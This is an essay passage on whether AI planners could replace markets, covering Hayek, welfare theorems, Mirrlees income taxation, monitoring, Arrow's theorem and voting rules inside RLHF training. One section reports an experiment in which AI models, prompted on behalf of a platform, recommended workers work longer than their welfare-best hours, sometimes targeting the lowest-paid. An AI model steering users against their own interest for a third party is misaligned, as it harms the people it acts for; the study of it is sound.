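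This seems too strong for sparkling water. A system with enough records of past purchases might predict both choices better than you could, and Davidson agrees that AI could forecast higher demand for cold drinks on some days. But those records exist because millions of people have bought drinks with their own money at many different prices. A planner that replaced the market would inherit the records, but they would go out of date. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, likewise argues that simulated prices can't replace prices from real exchange, with its profits and losses. He accepts that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, and would use it inside a market economy.

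New products are harder to predict. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 although the company's surveys suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute's essay argues that people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced it.

Davidson thinks AI could not play Morita's part because it relies only on past data. He cites a 2023 finding that language models could not generalize beyond their training data, but that finding is a poor guide to current systems. An inventive AI planner might well have thought of the Walkman, but it would still have had to make some and put them on sale to learn whether people would buy them. A planner can run such trials, but if customers pay from their own limited budgets, each trial is a small market. The planner would also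 have to fund ideas it expected to fail, whereas in a market anyone who can raise the money can test a hunch that everybody else thinks is wrong.

Tacit skill is a weaker argument against planning. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something, and argues that a machine could not replace her judgement because it lacks her place in the community. But the essay admits that the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that schooling in theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. Machines learned to drive without anyone first putting the skill into words, and they may learn to judge borrowers in the same way.

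### Could a fully informed planner beat the market?

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib defend markets even for a future with superintelligent AI. They distinguish aggregating information from eliciting it from people. AI may well take over the aggregation, but they doubt that it could replace markets in eliciting tacit knowledge, which people reveal when they choose among real products at real prices.

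They then offer an argument that would hold even if the planner had all the information. It uses the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off, and a change that helps someone and hurts nobody is a Pareto improvement. The first theorem is that competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient allocation if, among other conditions, nobody has the power to set prices and no costs fall on outsiders. The second is that, under further assumptions, markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation from a suitable starting distribution of wealth. A government could create that distribution with lump-sum transfers, which are payments whose size people cannot affect.

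Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligent AI planner that wants to maximize social welfare in a world where innovation has run out and information is no longer a problem. By the first welfare theorem, the planner could not make a Pareto improvement on a market free of failures. If it preferred a different distribution, the market could also reach it after lump-sum transfers. They conclude that the planner could at best get the same result more cheaply.

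Without the transfers, this is a modest claim. Suppose Ann owns 90 of the 100 loaves and Ben owns 10. That is Pareto efficient, because any change takes bread from one of them. Their total welfare is 15.8, and a planner who adds up welfare would move 70 loaves to Ben to reach the first best of 22.4. To get there by a lump-sum transfer, the government would have to know that Ben gains more from bread, which it cannot learn by asking. The argument therefore shows that a market with an omniscient tax office does as well as an omniscient planner. Actual governments tax income and spending, which people can change to reduce their bill.

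The other premise, that markets do not fail, is false for the factory on the river. When the owner cuts output from 6 tonnes to 4, he loses $4 and the neighbours gain $8. If they pay him $6, both sides are better off, so a planner could make a Pareto improvement. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make such deals easier by lowering the cost of negotiating and of checking that people keep their word. With no such costs and perfect information, the owner and the neighbours could agree on 4 tonnes without a planner.

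But markets also fail in less visible ways when information is imperfect. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Stiglitz and Greenwald find that some tax or subsidy could almost always make a Pareto improvement in such economies. For example, suppose a smoke alarm costs $10 and saves its owner $2 in uninsured fire losses and the insurer $15. Insurers cannot see who has an alarm, so they offer no discount, and nobody buys one. An insurer that subsidized alarms in shops would mostly reduce its rivals' claims. If a government pays $9 towards each alarm and taxes every household $9, people will pay the remaining $1. Once competition has brought premiums down by $15, each household is $7 better off.

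Goldstein and Salib would reply that a democratic government can provide the subsidy, since the liberalism they defend includes policies to correct market failures. That is a fair reply, but it means comparing an AI planner with a market economy plus a government that corrects market failures, and the welfare theorems do not show how well that government will behave.

Their two arguments are also hard to combine, because the welfare theorems assume known goods and settled preferences, and Hayek attacked that assumption. In 1968 he called it absurd to analyse competition as if the process were already complete. He defended markets by comparing them with the available alternatives, and AI has since added to those alternatives.

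### How much the planner has to decide

Better AI removes much of the objection that a planner would have too much information to process, and it is steadily weakening the objection that people cannot put what they know into words. It helps much less with facts that people have a reason to hide or will learn only by making choices. How much the planner needs those facts depends on what it has to decide.

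A planner could bring the factory's output to 4 tonnes by ordering it or by setting a tax of $4 per tonne. Suppose the owner's costs then rise by $2 per tonne, so that his daily profit before tax is 10q − q². The best output is now 3 tonnes. Under the tax, he cuts production to 3 at once because that earns him the most. Under the order, he keeps making 4, and society loses $1 a day until the planner finds out. To set the tax, the planner needs to know that each tonne does $4 of damage, but it doesn't need to know the owner's costs.

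An AI system connected to the factory's accounts might notice the change within minutes and issue a new order, so the tax would have little advantage. But a tax on the waste itself would give the owner a reason to look for a cleaner process that neither the owner nor the planner has thought of.

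## Would total monitoring remove the limits that private information puts on policy?

A planner who wants to redistribute income needs to know how much each person could earn. People know this about themselves, but those who could earn the most won't reveal it if they expect to be taxed more as a result. *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation* (Mirrlees, 1971) provides the standard model of this problem. In it, the state observes each person's income, but not their ability (how much they can produce in an hour) or how long they work. It therefore has to tax an able person who works a little the same as a less able person who works a lot if their incomes are equal.

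If the state taxes high incomes too heavily, able people will work less and pass for less able. A workable policy therefore has to be incentive compatible, meaning that it gives people no reason to hide or misstate what only they know. An AI system that monitored everyone closely enough to measure their ability could ignore this requirement.

### A worked example

Suppose Clara can produce 2 in a full day and Dan can produce 1. Each has utility ln c + ln(1 − l), where c is consumption and l is the share of the day spent working. Without taxes, both work half the day. Clara consumes 1 and Dan 0.5, and their utilities are about −0.69 and −1.39. (The numbers are negative only because logarithms of fractions are negative.)

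A fully informed planner who maximizes the sum of utilities, one of several possible objectives, would give Clara and Dan the same consumption, because a little more would then benefit each of them equally. It would have Clara work more than Dan, because she produces twice as much per hour. At this first best, both consume 0.75, Clara works 0.625 of the day and Dan works 0.25. Clara earns 1.25 and gives 0.5 to Dan. Their utilities are now about −1.27 and −0.58 respectively, so Clara has become worse off than Dan. Mirrlees found the same reversal in his own model and called it "an interesting curiosity".

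The planner can get Clara and Dan to choose these hours without ordering them to work, by sending Clara a fixed bill of 0.5 and Dan a fixed grant of 0.5. But it has to know which of them is Clara. If it sees only incomes, she can work an eighth of the day, earn 0.25 as Dan does, and collect the grant. She then gets about −0.42, which is better than she would do with no taxes at all, and nobody pays the bill that was meant to fund the grant.

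The best plan for a state that can see only incomes is much more modest. Clara earns 1.08 and keeps 0.92, while Dan earns 0.36 and consumes 0.52. This leaves Clara exactly as well off as she would be if she imitated Dan, so she has no reason to do it. The plan also discourages Dan from working more by taking about 19% of anything extra he earns. He would work more if he kept his full wage. But Clara can earn any given income with half his effort, so offering him more work and more pay would tempt her to imitate him.

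| Policy | Clara pays Dan | Clara's utility | Dan's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 0 | −0.69 | −1.39 | −2.08 |
| Best income tax | 0.16 | −0.86 | −1.10 | −1.96 |
| Ability known, utilities made equal | 0.24 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −1.90 |
| Ability known, total maximized (first best) | 0.50 | −1.27 | −0.58 | −1.84 |

The income tax achieves about half of the possible gain in total utility. A planner that knew each person's ability could achieve the other half, which is equivalent to 6% more consumption for both people. Very little of this second half comes from removing waste. If the planner used its knowledge only to stop discouraging Dan from working, and left Clara as well off as under the income tax, Dan's utility would rise by 0.01. Nearly all the rest comes from taking more from Clara.

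### How much would the information be worth?

Mirrlees thought the gap between the best income tax and the full optimum was "rather large". In one of his numerical cases, a person who could earn nothing would consume 0.19 at the full optimum and only 0.03 under the income tax. He had expected his analysis to support high tax rates, but concluded that the income tax reduces inequality much less effectively than people had thought.

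Later models with only two kinds of worker give a smaller gap between the first best and the best income tax. *Optimum Taxation with Errors in Administration* (Stern, 1982) puts the welfare gain over having no taxes, measured as an equivalent amount of consumption, at 13.6% for the first best and 11.4% for the best income tax. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) studfor an economy in which robots can replace routine workers but not others, and found that an income tax designed by Mirrlees's method came "relatively close" to the first best, while the existing US tax system did far worse than either. With only two kinds of worker, the tax has to deter fewer ways of posing as another kind, which may explain part of the difference from Mirrlees's results.

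Guerreiro and his co-authors warn that such a tax is complex and may be hard to implement. AI could help with that without more monitoring, and it has already designed tax schedules for simulated economies. If these two-type models are a fair guide, better use of the information tax offices already have would bring most of the benefit.

### Should anyone want the first best?

There is a respectable argument that even Clara should favor the first best. If neither person knew yet who would have which wage, each would expect a utility of −0.92 at the first best, −0.98 under the income tax and −1.04 without taxes, so both would choose the first best as a kind of insurance. Guerreiro and colleagues offer this reading of their own planner's objective. But people disagree once they know their places. In their model, routine workers rank the first best above every other policy, and non-routine workers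 rank it last.

The reversal comes from the planner's objective as well as its information. A planner that knew everyone's ability could instead stop at the third row of the table, where Clara and Dan are equally well off. That policy also needs monitoring, because Clara would do better by posing as Dan.

In *The Optimal Taxation of Height*, Mankiw and Weinzierl (2009) tested people's willingness to accept such policies with a trait that anyone can see. Economists call such a trait a tag if the state uses it as a sign of ability. Tall people earn more on average, and nobody can easily become shorter to save tax. Among 1,738 white American men in their thirties, those at least 73 inches tall had average wages 16% higher than those under 70 inches. The best utilitarian tax would therefore charge a tall man earning $50,000 about $4,500 more than a short man with the same income. The welfare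 gain is small, worth 0.19% of total income.

The tax takes money from some badly paid tall men and gives it to some well-paid short ones. Tall men as a group have lower utility than short men, much as Clara does. Mankiw and Weinzierl also looked for a height tax that would leave nobody worse off. In the best one they found, the middle group paid an average of $4.15 a year, while the short received $2.90 and the tall $2.37. As in the example, almost all the benefit of the extra information depends on making some people worse off. They conclude that economists must either support a height tax or amend the utilitarian theory that implies it.

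Weinzierl (2012), in *Why do we Redistribute so Much but Tag so Little?*, amends the utilitarian aim to explain why real governments redistribute a great deal but tag only traits that almost certainly mean a low capacity to earn, such as blindness or disability. He suggests that people combine the utilitarian aim with an older principle of equal sacrifice, under which everyone should lose the same amount of well-being by paying tax. The principle counts against a height tax, because a tall man with poor earning power would sacrifice more than a short man with the same earning power. In simulations that gave both ideas some weight, the best policy included a tag for blindness but none for height, gender or race, and still redistributed substantially.

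A perfect measure of ability would answer part of this objection, since the state would no longer tax anyone on an average that did not fit them, but people could still object to being taxed on what they could do. Weinzierl quotes John Rawls's argument that a tax on potential earnings would force able people into occupations that pay enough to cover it. Suppose Clara could earn 2 a day as a lawyer but would rather teach for 1. If she owed a fixed tax of 0.5, she would have to teach for half of each day just to pay it. Her best option as a teacher would be to work three-quarters of the day and consume 0.25, for a utility of −2.77 plus whatever pleasure she takes in teaching. Under an income tax, she could pay less by choosing to teach.

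### Can monitoring reveal ability?

Mirrlees proposed getting round the problem by basing the tax on hours worked as well as income. The state could then divide income by hours to find each person's wage. He thought such a tax "would not be fully practicable", but AI could now record everyone's hours. Even so, Clara could spend a quarter of the day at her desk, work at half speed and earn 0.25, which would make her record identical to Dan's. If slow work is as tiresome to her as fast work, she gets −0.58 instead of −1.27, so she would still choose to work slowly. To prevent this, a monitoring system would have to detect whether she is able to work faster.

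His other suggestion was to measure potential directly, with something like an IQ test. People might do badly on purpose, but he thought a high score could carry so much prestige that few would. That is less convincing if a high score also means paying higher taxes for life.

People could also respond by never acquiring the ability. Being able to produce 2 a day instead of 1 raises a person's utility by 0.69 without taxes and by 0.25 under the best income tax, but lowers it by 0.69 at the first best. If Clara stands for a large group who had to study for years to reach her wage, none of them would have a financial reason to start studying under the first best. If they all stayed unskilled, everybody would end up with a utility of −1.39 and the planner would have nothing to redistribute.

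To avoid this, the planner could tax the potential people are born with rather than the skills they develop. Mankiw and Weinzierl remark that, as science advances, having the right genes could become the ideal tag. But a forecast made at birth will sometimes be wrong, and the errors can do serious harm. If the state mistakes Dan for Clara and taxes him 0.5, the highest utility he can reach is −2.77, far below what he would have without taxes.

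Stern calculated how many such errors a state can make before an income tax becomes better than sorting. In his model, the state can either sort people into skilled and unskilled groups and pay or charge each group a different fixed amount, or use an income tax, which needs no sorting. Sorting at random would put half the people in the wrong group. A state almost indifferent to inequality should prefer sorting if it misclassifies fewer than 39.3% of people. The limit falls to 8.7% and then 6.5% as concern for inequality grows, and a state that cares only about the worst-off person should not sort at all if it might make any mistakes. In Clara and Dan's case, if each of them stands for a large group and the planner shrinks the payments to allow for errors, sorting beats the best income tax up to an error rate of about 13%.

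AI could reduce such errors a good deal. Stern also found that the limit rises from 8.7% to 28.5% if unskilled people can always get a mistake against them corrected, so a reliable appeals process might help as much as a better classifier.

A planner that learns about people gradually has another difficulty, because it cannot easily commit to ignoring what it learns. Suppose it starts with the income tax in the table. Clara reveals her ability by earning 1.08 in the first year, and a planner that maximizes total utility will use this to tax her 0.5 in the second. Her utility is −0.86 in the first year and −1.27 in the second. If she poses as Dan in both years, and few others do the same, it is −0.86 and then −0.42. She will therefore hide her ability from the start, although the first year's tax alone gives her no reason to. A planner whose only goal is the general welfare would be especially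 tempted to use the information, so it might need a law that prevents it from doing so.

### When an AI agent chooses the hours

AI may also create new private information. In Mirrlees's model people choose their own hours, so their choices are evidence of what is good for them. Workers' hours may stop being evidence of this if they let an AI assistant or a platform's scheduling system choose for them. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, September 2026) adds such an agent to the tax problem. The government then lacks information about both the worker's ability and the rule the agent uses to turn her preferences into hours.

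For example, an income of 1.2 might belong to someone who can produce 2.4 a day and freely works half of it, or to Clara, if her agent has booked her for 0.6 of the day instead of the half she would choose. Suppose a small tax rise makes both work slightly less. Apart from the tax itself, the first person loses almost nothing, because she was already working the amount that suited her best and a small change from that amount hardly matters. Clara gains, because she was working too much. Zhang and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can remain even when two economies have the same preferences, abilities, tax schedule, incomes and response of income to tax. The case for a higher tax rate is therefore stronger than one would infer from the income data where agents overwork people, and weaker where they underwork them.

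To see how real systems might behave, they ran 4,500 trials on five AI models. Each trial listed options from 5 to 70 hours of work a week, with the resulting income and fatigue and a score for the worker's welfare. When the prompt asked the model to act as a faithful assistant, it chose the best-scoring option in all 450 runs. In other runs the prompt described a platform that wanted more work completed, and the models then diverged:

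| Model | Longer hours than the best option | Shorter hours | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 0 | 711 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 15 | 684 |
| GLM | 20 | 65 | 635 |
| GPT-mini | 196 | 11 | 513 |
| Qwen | 132 | 92 | 496 |

GPT-mini recommended most of its extra hours for the lowest-paid workers, with an average of 4.4 more a week for the two poorest of the five profiles. The workers were invented, so these results do not show how much real agents distort anyone's hours. But all five models had the same instructions and their recommendations still differed, so knowing an agent's instructions is not enough to predict what it will choose.

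Watching Clara more closely would not settle the matter either. A person who minded work less than she does would be happy to work 0.6 of the day, so the monitor would need to know her preferences as well as her ability and hours. Examining the agent may be easier. Zhang and co-authors suggest that providers disclose the agent's objectives and report how its recommendations respond to wages and taxes, that auditors see selected logs, and that users be able to override the agent. An auditor can also rerun the agent with a different wage or tax rate, which nobody can do with Clara.

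### Reading preferences instead of asking for them

People may also gain by misstating their preferences in public decisions. Suppose seven residents vote on what to build. Three want a library, three want a pool, and the seventh wants a park but prefers a pool to a library. The option with the most votes wins, and the library wins ties. If the seventh resident votes honestly, the library is built. If she votes for the pool, she gets her second choice instead of her last.

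Another voting rule might remove this opportunity, but it would create others. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that every voting rule creates such opportunities if at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, the rule does not use chance, and no single voter always gets her way. The theorem does not apply to the income tax in the example because the possible preferences there are restricted. The planner already knows that Clara and Dan both like consumption and leisure, and at what rate they would trade one for the other.

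If an AI system could read the residents' rankings without asking them, the theorem would no longer be an obstacle, because the seventh resident would have no ballot to falsify. The planner could then apply any rule to the true rankings, but it would still have to choose one.

In practice, an AI system would probably infer preferences from what people buy, read and say. Gibbard's result applies here too, because it covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome, not only voting. Once the seventh resident knows that the system counts visits to the pool, she may go swimming just to raise the count. Pretending in this way takes more effort than filling in a ballot, and in a city of a million people one person's visits hardly matter, so most residents would not bother, though an organized group might. Clara has a much stronger motive to mislead the tax office, because her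 own bill depends on what it believes about her. Only signals that people cannot control, such as a future kind of brain scan, would avoid the problem entirely.

### The cost of being watched

A planner that cares about welfare has to count how being monitored affects people. In the example, moving from the best income tax to perfect information is worth about 6% of consumption. If living under observation bothers Clara and Dan as much as losing 6% of their consumption would, the planner should not monitor them. In Stern's main case, the gain is only about 2%. These figures also leave out the cost of running the system.

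Enforcement has drawbacks too. Mirrlees assumed that nobody could emigrate, and he noted that the threat of emigration strongly influences how progressive actual taxes are. Moving from the first best to a country without redistribution would be worth as much to Clara as a 78% increase in consumption. If she leaves, Dan goes back to −1.39. The planner must either take less from her or stop her from leaving, and a closed border harms everyone who wants to cross it for other reasons.

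Some objections are hard to express as a percentage of consumption. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, describe SyRI, a Dutch system that linked personal data from several sources to look for welfare fraud. A court held that this linking breached the European right to privacy. They also argue that an AI system that designs taxes to reduce inequality would, even if it worked as intended, crowd out other political values and weaken people's sense that they direct their own lives. They see one advantage in such a system, that it forces a government to state its aims openly. A planner can include privacy and self-direction in its calculation if people's welfare depends on them, but someone who regards privacy as a right would not accept that a large enough gain to Dan could justify violating it.

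Making the monitoring voluntary would help less than it seems. Dan would agree to a reliable test of ability because it would prove that he deserves the grant. Once everyone like Dan had taken the test, the planner could conclude that anyone who refused was like Clara, and bill her without monitoring her.

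## Is there a coherent social objective to pursue?

Suppose an AI planner can read people's preferences accurately and wants to build whatever its town as a whole prefers. Three residents rank the possible projects as follows:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Library | Pool | Park |
| Finn | Pool | Park | Library |
| Gita | Park | Library | Pool |

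Eva and Gita prefer the library to the pool, Eva and Finn prefer the pool to the park, and Finn and Gita prefer the park to the library. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever project the planner builds, two of the three residents would prefer the same alternative.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. He and others who worked on it studied how particular voting rules behaved. Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that people want from a rule and asked which rules have all of them.

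### Arrow's theorem

Arrow was looking for a rule that takes each person's ranking of some options and returns one ranking for society. It uses only rankings, whereas the function W in the bread example uses levels of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of individual rankings. |
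| Social ordering | The answer is always complete (it compares every two options, perhaps as a tie) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x above y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How society ranks x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y. |
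| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever the others want. |

Majority voting meets four of these conditions but fails social ordering, as the cycle shows. Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

In the proof, a group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of more than one person contains a smaller decisive group, so repeating this step leaves a single decisive person.

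The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on the fact that a group that gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees will get its way on every pair. Suppose a group gets the library ranked above the pool although everyone outside it prefers the pool. Now let the members rank the library first, the pool second and the park third, while the outsiders all put the pool first and rank the other two as they like. Society ranks the library above the pool, because the group gets its way on that pair, and the pool above the park, because everyone agrees. By transitivity, it ranks the library above the park. By independence, nobody's view of the pool can affect that comparison, so the group gets its way on the library and the park whatever the outsiders think of those two. Similar steps extend the group's power to every other pair.

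Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, the Evas and the Gitas. Everyone outside the group is a Finn. The rule has to handle every combination of rankings, so it has to handle the one in which they all rank the projects as their namesakes do. The Evas and Gitas agree that the library is better than the pool, and together they are decisive, so society ranks the library above the pool. It also has to place the park somewhere:

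- If it ranks the library above the park, the Evas have won a dispute against everybody else.
- If it does not, the park is at least level with the library, which is above the pool. So the park is above the pool, and the Gitas are the only people who wanted that.

So either the Evas or the Gitas have won alone, which makes that group decisive on everything. The same argument then applies to that group. In a city of a million people, halving the group each time leaves a single person, the dictator, after at most 20 rounds.

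Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, note that Arrow used this pattern of rankings in his own proof. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, makes the connection with Condorcet explicit by giving a straightforward procedure that finds, for any rule without a dictator, a set of rankings that leads to a contradiction.

The argument holds regardless of who applies the rule or how quickly. A more intelligent planner could collect the rankings faster, but it could not find a rule that does not exist. It might also think of a fourth project (a library with a pool in the basement and a garden on the roof) that all three residents would put first. That would settle what to build in this town, but the planner would still need a rule for towns where nobody can think of such a project.

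The political scientist William Riker went too far in concluding from the theorem that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Plenty of rules break only one of the theorem's conditions, and some of the conditions may not be worth keeping.

### Restricting preferences or relaxing independence

Unrestricted domain looks like the easiest condition to give up, since people's preferences usually have some pattern. Suppose the town only has to decide how large a pool to build. Each resident has an ideal size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed that majority voting among an odd number of people with these preferences produces a consistent ranking. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the preferences in Condorcet's cycle can't be single-peaked, whatever order one puts the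 options in. Whichever of the three projects is in the middle will be somebody's last choice, which can't happen with single-peaked preferences.

A planner's main job is to decide who gets what, and people's preferences about that follow a less helpful pattern. Suppose Eva, Finn and Gita have to share 100 loaves and each wants as many as possible. If the planner proposes 50 for Eva, 50 for Finn and none for Gita, then Eva and Gita would both prefer 60, 0 and 40. Finn and Gita would prefer 0, 10 and 90 to that, and Eva and Finn would then prefer to return to 50, 50 and 0. Arrow accepted that a rule for selfish people need not cover unselfish rankings, but selfish rankings alone can produce a cycle.

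Independence is the most disputed condition. The rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, another eighteenth-century Frenchman, does without it. With three options, each voter gives 3 points to the best, 2 to the next and 1 to the worst. Suppose three residents rank the library first, the pool second and the park third, while two others rank the pool first, the park second and the library last:

| Project | Points with the park on the list | Points without it |
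|---|---|---|
| Library | 11 | 8 |
| Pool | 12 | 7 |
| Park | 7 | – |

Adding the park to the list changes the winner from the library to the pool, although nobody has changed their mind about the pool or the library. An official who wanted the pool could get it by proposing a park that the town had no intention of building.

The economist Eric Maskin has defended the rule by weakening independence. In his version, described in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025), society's ranking of two options can also depend on how many others each voter places between them, as a sign of how strongly the voter feels. He shows that this weaker condition can single out Borda's rule. In the example, the two supporters of the pool place the park between it and the library, so the rule treats their preference as stronger than that of the other three. That may be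 right, but the number of options in between is rather weak evidence of strong feeling, because it depends on who wrote the list. If the list had three slightly different parks instead of one, the pool's lead would grow from 1 point to 5.

Sana and colleagues measure how badly a rule breaks a condition, rather than only whether it does. Their independence score is based on removing each candidate in turn and checking how far the order of the others changes. It is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it reverses completely every time. Their unanimity score is based on the pair for which the fewest voters agree with the result. If the share who agree, M, is below a half, the score is M/(1 − M); otherwise it is 1. In the five-person example, Borda's rule gets 0.67 for independence, because removing the park reverses the other two projects while removing either of the others changes nothing.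 It also gets 0.67 for unanimity, because only two voters in five agree with putting the pool above the library.

One study applied five voting rules to ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections. Borda's rule most often had the highest scores for both independence and unanimity. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, it scored 0.93 for independence and 1.00 for unanimity, while counting only first choices scored 0.80 and 0.44. All five rules put the same candidate first in that ward and disagreed only about the lower places.

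This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which the paper restates in terms of the scores: a rule that always gets a perfect score for independence and always scores above zero for unanimity is a dictatorship. But the scores suggest that violations of Arrow's conditions can be mild in practice, at least in elections with a handful of candidates. The scores omit other things people may want from a voting rule. Sana and colleagues mention proportionality, which requires that sizable minorities get some representation.

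### Does a society need consistent preferences?

The condition of social ordering requires a society's preferences to be as consistent as a sensible person's. In 1954 Buchanan objected that this transfers a property of individuals to a group. A person who preferred the library to the pool, the pool to the park and the park to the library would be confused. But a town has no mind, so Buchanan saw nothing wrong with its votes forming such a cycle. He even saw an advantage in cycles, because they stop any one majority from getting its way permanently.

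According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow gave a different reason for the condition in the second edition of his book, arguing that a transitive ranking makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. Suppose the town votes on two projects and then pits the winner against the third. Whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the project. If the first vote is between the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the park. If the first vote is between the pool and the park, the library is the final winner, and if it is between the park and the library, the pool is.

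Buchanan's objection defends parliaments better than it defends planners. A parliament can reverse a policy after an election, and nobody need assume it was maximizing anything, but a planner that maximizes social welfare needs a consistent ranking of the options. If it took the residents' cycle as its goal, it would replace the library with the park, the park with the pool, and the pool with the library again.

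Perhaps the planner could manage with a less demanding kind of ranking. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that path independence requires strict preferences to be transitive, but not ties. The library could tie with the pool, and the pool with the park, while the library ranked above the park. Allan Gibbard had already shown that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, this weaker requirement leads to an oligarchy instead of a dictator. The oligarchy is a group that gets whatever all its members want, and each member has a veto.

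The least objectionable oligarchy includes everybody. Society then never ranks one option above another if even one person strictly prefers the second. This is close to Wicksell's rule of near-unanimity, and also to the partial ordering that Korinek and Balwit settled for. A planner following this rule would not let bread rot. But if Ann and Ben both want as much bread as possible, all 101 ways of dividing 100 whole loaves between them rank equally, so the planner gets no guidance on how to divide the bread, which is the question it was meant to answer.

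### A ranking for one set of preferences

Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson had developed the idea of a social welfare function before Arrow wrote. Samuelson replied that Arrow's theorem was irrelevant to it, because a planner needs to rank outcomes only for the preferences people actually have, not for every preference they might have had. The economist Ian Little had made a similar point in 1952. If tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to demand that the new order resemble the old one in any particular way. Independence does demand a resemblance, because it links the rule's rankings for different sets of preferences.

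An AI planner strengthens this reply. Arrow wanted a rule for all combinations because he assumed that society would have to choose the rule before it knew people's preferences. A planner that already knew them would have only one combination to deal with. (It would still need something to go on when people changed their minds.)

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several economists proved that similar impossibilities arise with one fixed set of preferences. They replaced independence with neutrality, which applies within that set and requires society to treat two pairs of options alike if people's preferences line up in the same way on both. If Ann prefers x to y and w to z, and Ben disagrees on both, society must side with the same person both times or call both a tie.

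Feldman and Serrano give a very short proof for two people. Suppose Ann ranks the projects library, pool, park, and Ben ranks them park, library, pool. Both prefer the library to the pool, so society does too. If society ranks the library above the park, it sides with Ann, and by neutrality it must side with her in every disagreement. If it ranks the park above the library, the same goes for Ben. If it ranks the two equally, the park must be above the pool, because the library is. That also sides with Ben, so in every case one of them is a dictator.

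Feldman and Serrano extend the result to larger groups by strengthening neutrality and assuming more varied disagreement. Earlier versions needed many options to guarantee enough variety. One needed at least 27 options for three people, while Feldman and Serrano's condition can hold with only three options.

A dictator of this kind may be harmless. If everybody has the same ranking, each person counts as a dictator, because society's ranking always matches theirs. Feldman and Serrano accept this, but their theorems assume that people disagree, so following one person means overruling somebody else.

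Samuelson thought the fault lay with neutrality, which he called "anything but reasonable". He imagined two people who each want all 100 chocolates in a box. If the first person has all 100, many observers would say it would be better to give one to the second. The first person objects and the second approves. They disagree in the same way about every further chocolate, so neutrality requires society to side with the second person each time, until the first has none.

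Feldman and Serrano answer that society could call all the divisions equally good, and that majority voting is itself neutral. Neither answer helps a planner much, because the first gives no way to choose between divisions and the second shows only that majority voting has the same flaw. Samuelson's example works because the first person plainly has 100 chocolates and the second has none, and a neutral rule has to ignore that.

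Each version of W in the bread example compared Ann's welfare with Ben's, and each gave a complete and transitive ranking of every possible division. Arrow had excluded such comparisons because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. Peter Hammond argued for using them in "Why Ethical Measures of Inequality Need Interpersonal Comparisons", the paper in which he proved one of the results for fixed preferences. If such comparisons do make sense, the theorem no longer applies, and the planner has many coherent objectives to choose from. It cannot determine from people's rankings which one to adopt.

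### The voting rule inside AI training

AI developers already combine conflicting judgements in a way that amounts to a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company asks people which of two responses from a language model they prefer. It uses their answers to fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). The fitting procedure tries to make the share of people who prefer y to z match

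1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The company then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. If people disagree, a single set of scores has to combine their views. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, as an implicit rule for combining them.

Early work mostly gave general warnings. In 2023, Abhilash Mishra argued that Arrow's theorem and a related result by Amartya Sen about individual rights rule out aligning one model with everybody by democratic means. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and co-authors urged developers to use social choice theory to handle conflicting feedback. Researchers have since worked out which rules the training methods follow.

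*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys these results. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the standard method ranks responses exactly as Borda's rule does. Suppose the library, the pool and the park are three answers to a question about what the town should build, and the five residents from the earlier example judge them. Three of the five prefer the library answer to the pool answer, but all five prefer the pool answer to the park answer. A resident picked at random therefore prefers the pool answer to a randomly chosen rival 70% of the time, against 60% for the library answer, so the pool answer gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 58% of people prefer it to the library answer, when the true figure is 40%.

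Some developers replace each set of judgements with the majority's verdict before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that this turns the method into Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each response wins. The library answer wins both of its contests and comes first, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning changes the winner.

Borda's rule also makes training sensitive to reworded duplicates. Suppose seven people in ten rank the answers library, pool, park, and the other three rank them pool, park, library. The library answer leads by 70% to 65%. If the developers add a second version of the park answer in different words, the pool answer rises to 77% and wins. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. The survey describes one remedy, which is to give less weight to responses that resemble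 many others, but somebody has to decide which responses count as similar.

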